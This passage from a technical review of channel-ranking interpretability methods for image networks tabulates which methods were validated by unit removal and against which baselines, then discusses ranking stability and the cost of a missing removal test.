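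| One-at-a-time ranking (Bau and colleagues) | yes, ranked on training images and tested on validation images | keeping only the top 20 |
| Greedy removal (Zhou and colleagues) | yes | random channels |
| Neuron Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou) | yes | random filters and other rankings |
| Features selected by regression (Oramas and colleagues) | yes, for all classes together | random features |
| CRAFT (Fel and colleagues) | concepts inside the network | TCAV's order |
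| CHIP (Cui and colleagues) | no | none |
| Averaged channel masks (Fong and colleagues) | no | none |
| One mask per class (Wang, Hu and Su) | no | none |

The methods that rank units by removing them have the strongest evidence, though it comes from tests that also remove units, which favours them. There is much less evidence on whether the rankings are stable. None of these studies appears to have compared rankings from two halves of a class's images. CHIP's random gate patterns could change its ranking from one run to the next, and Wu and colleagues don't report how much AfI's scores would change with a newly trained occluder.

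The missing removal test for AfI would take 5,000 runs of the network per class to compare the top 20 channels with 99 random sets on 50 validation images. This is probably a small fraction of the compute needed to train the occluder.
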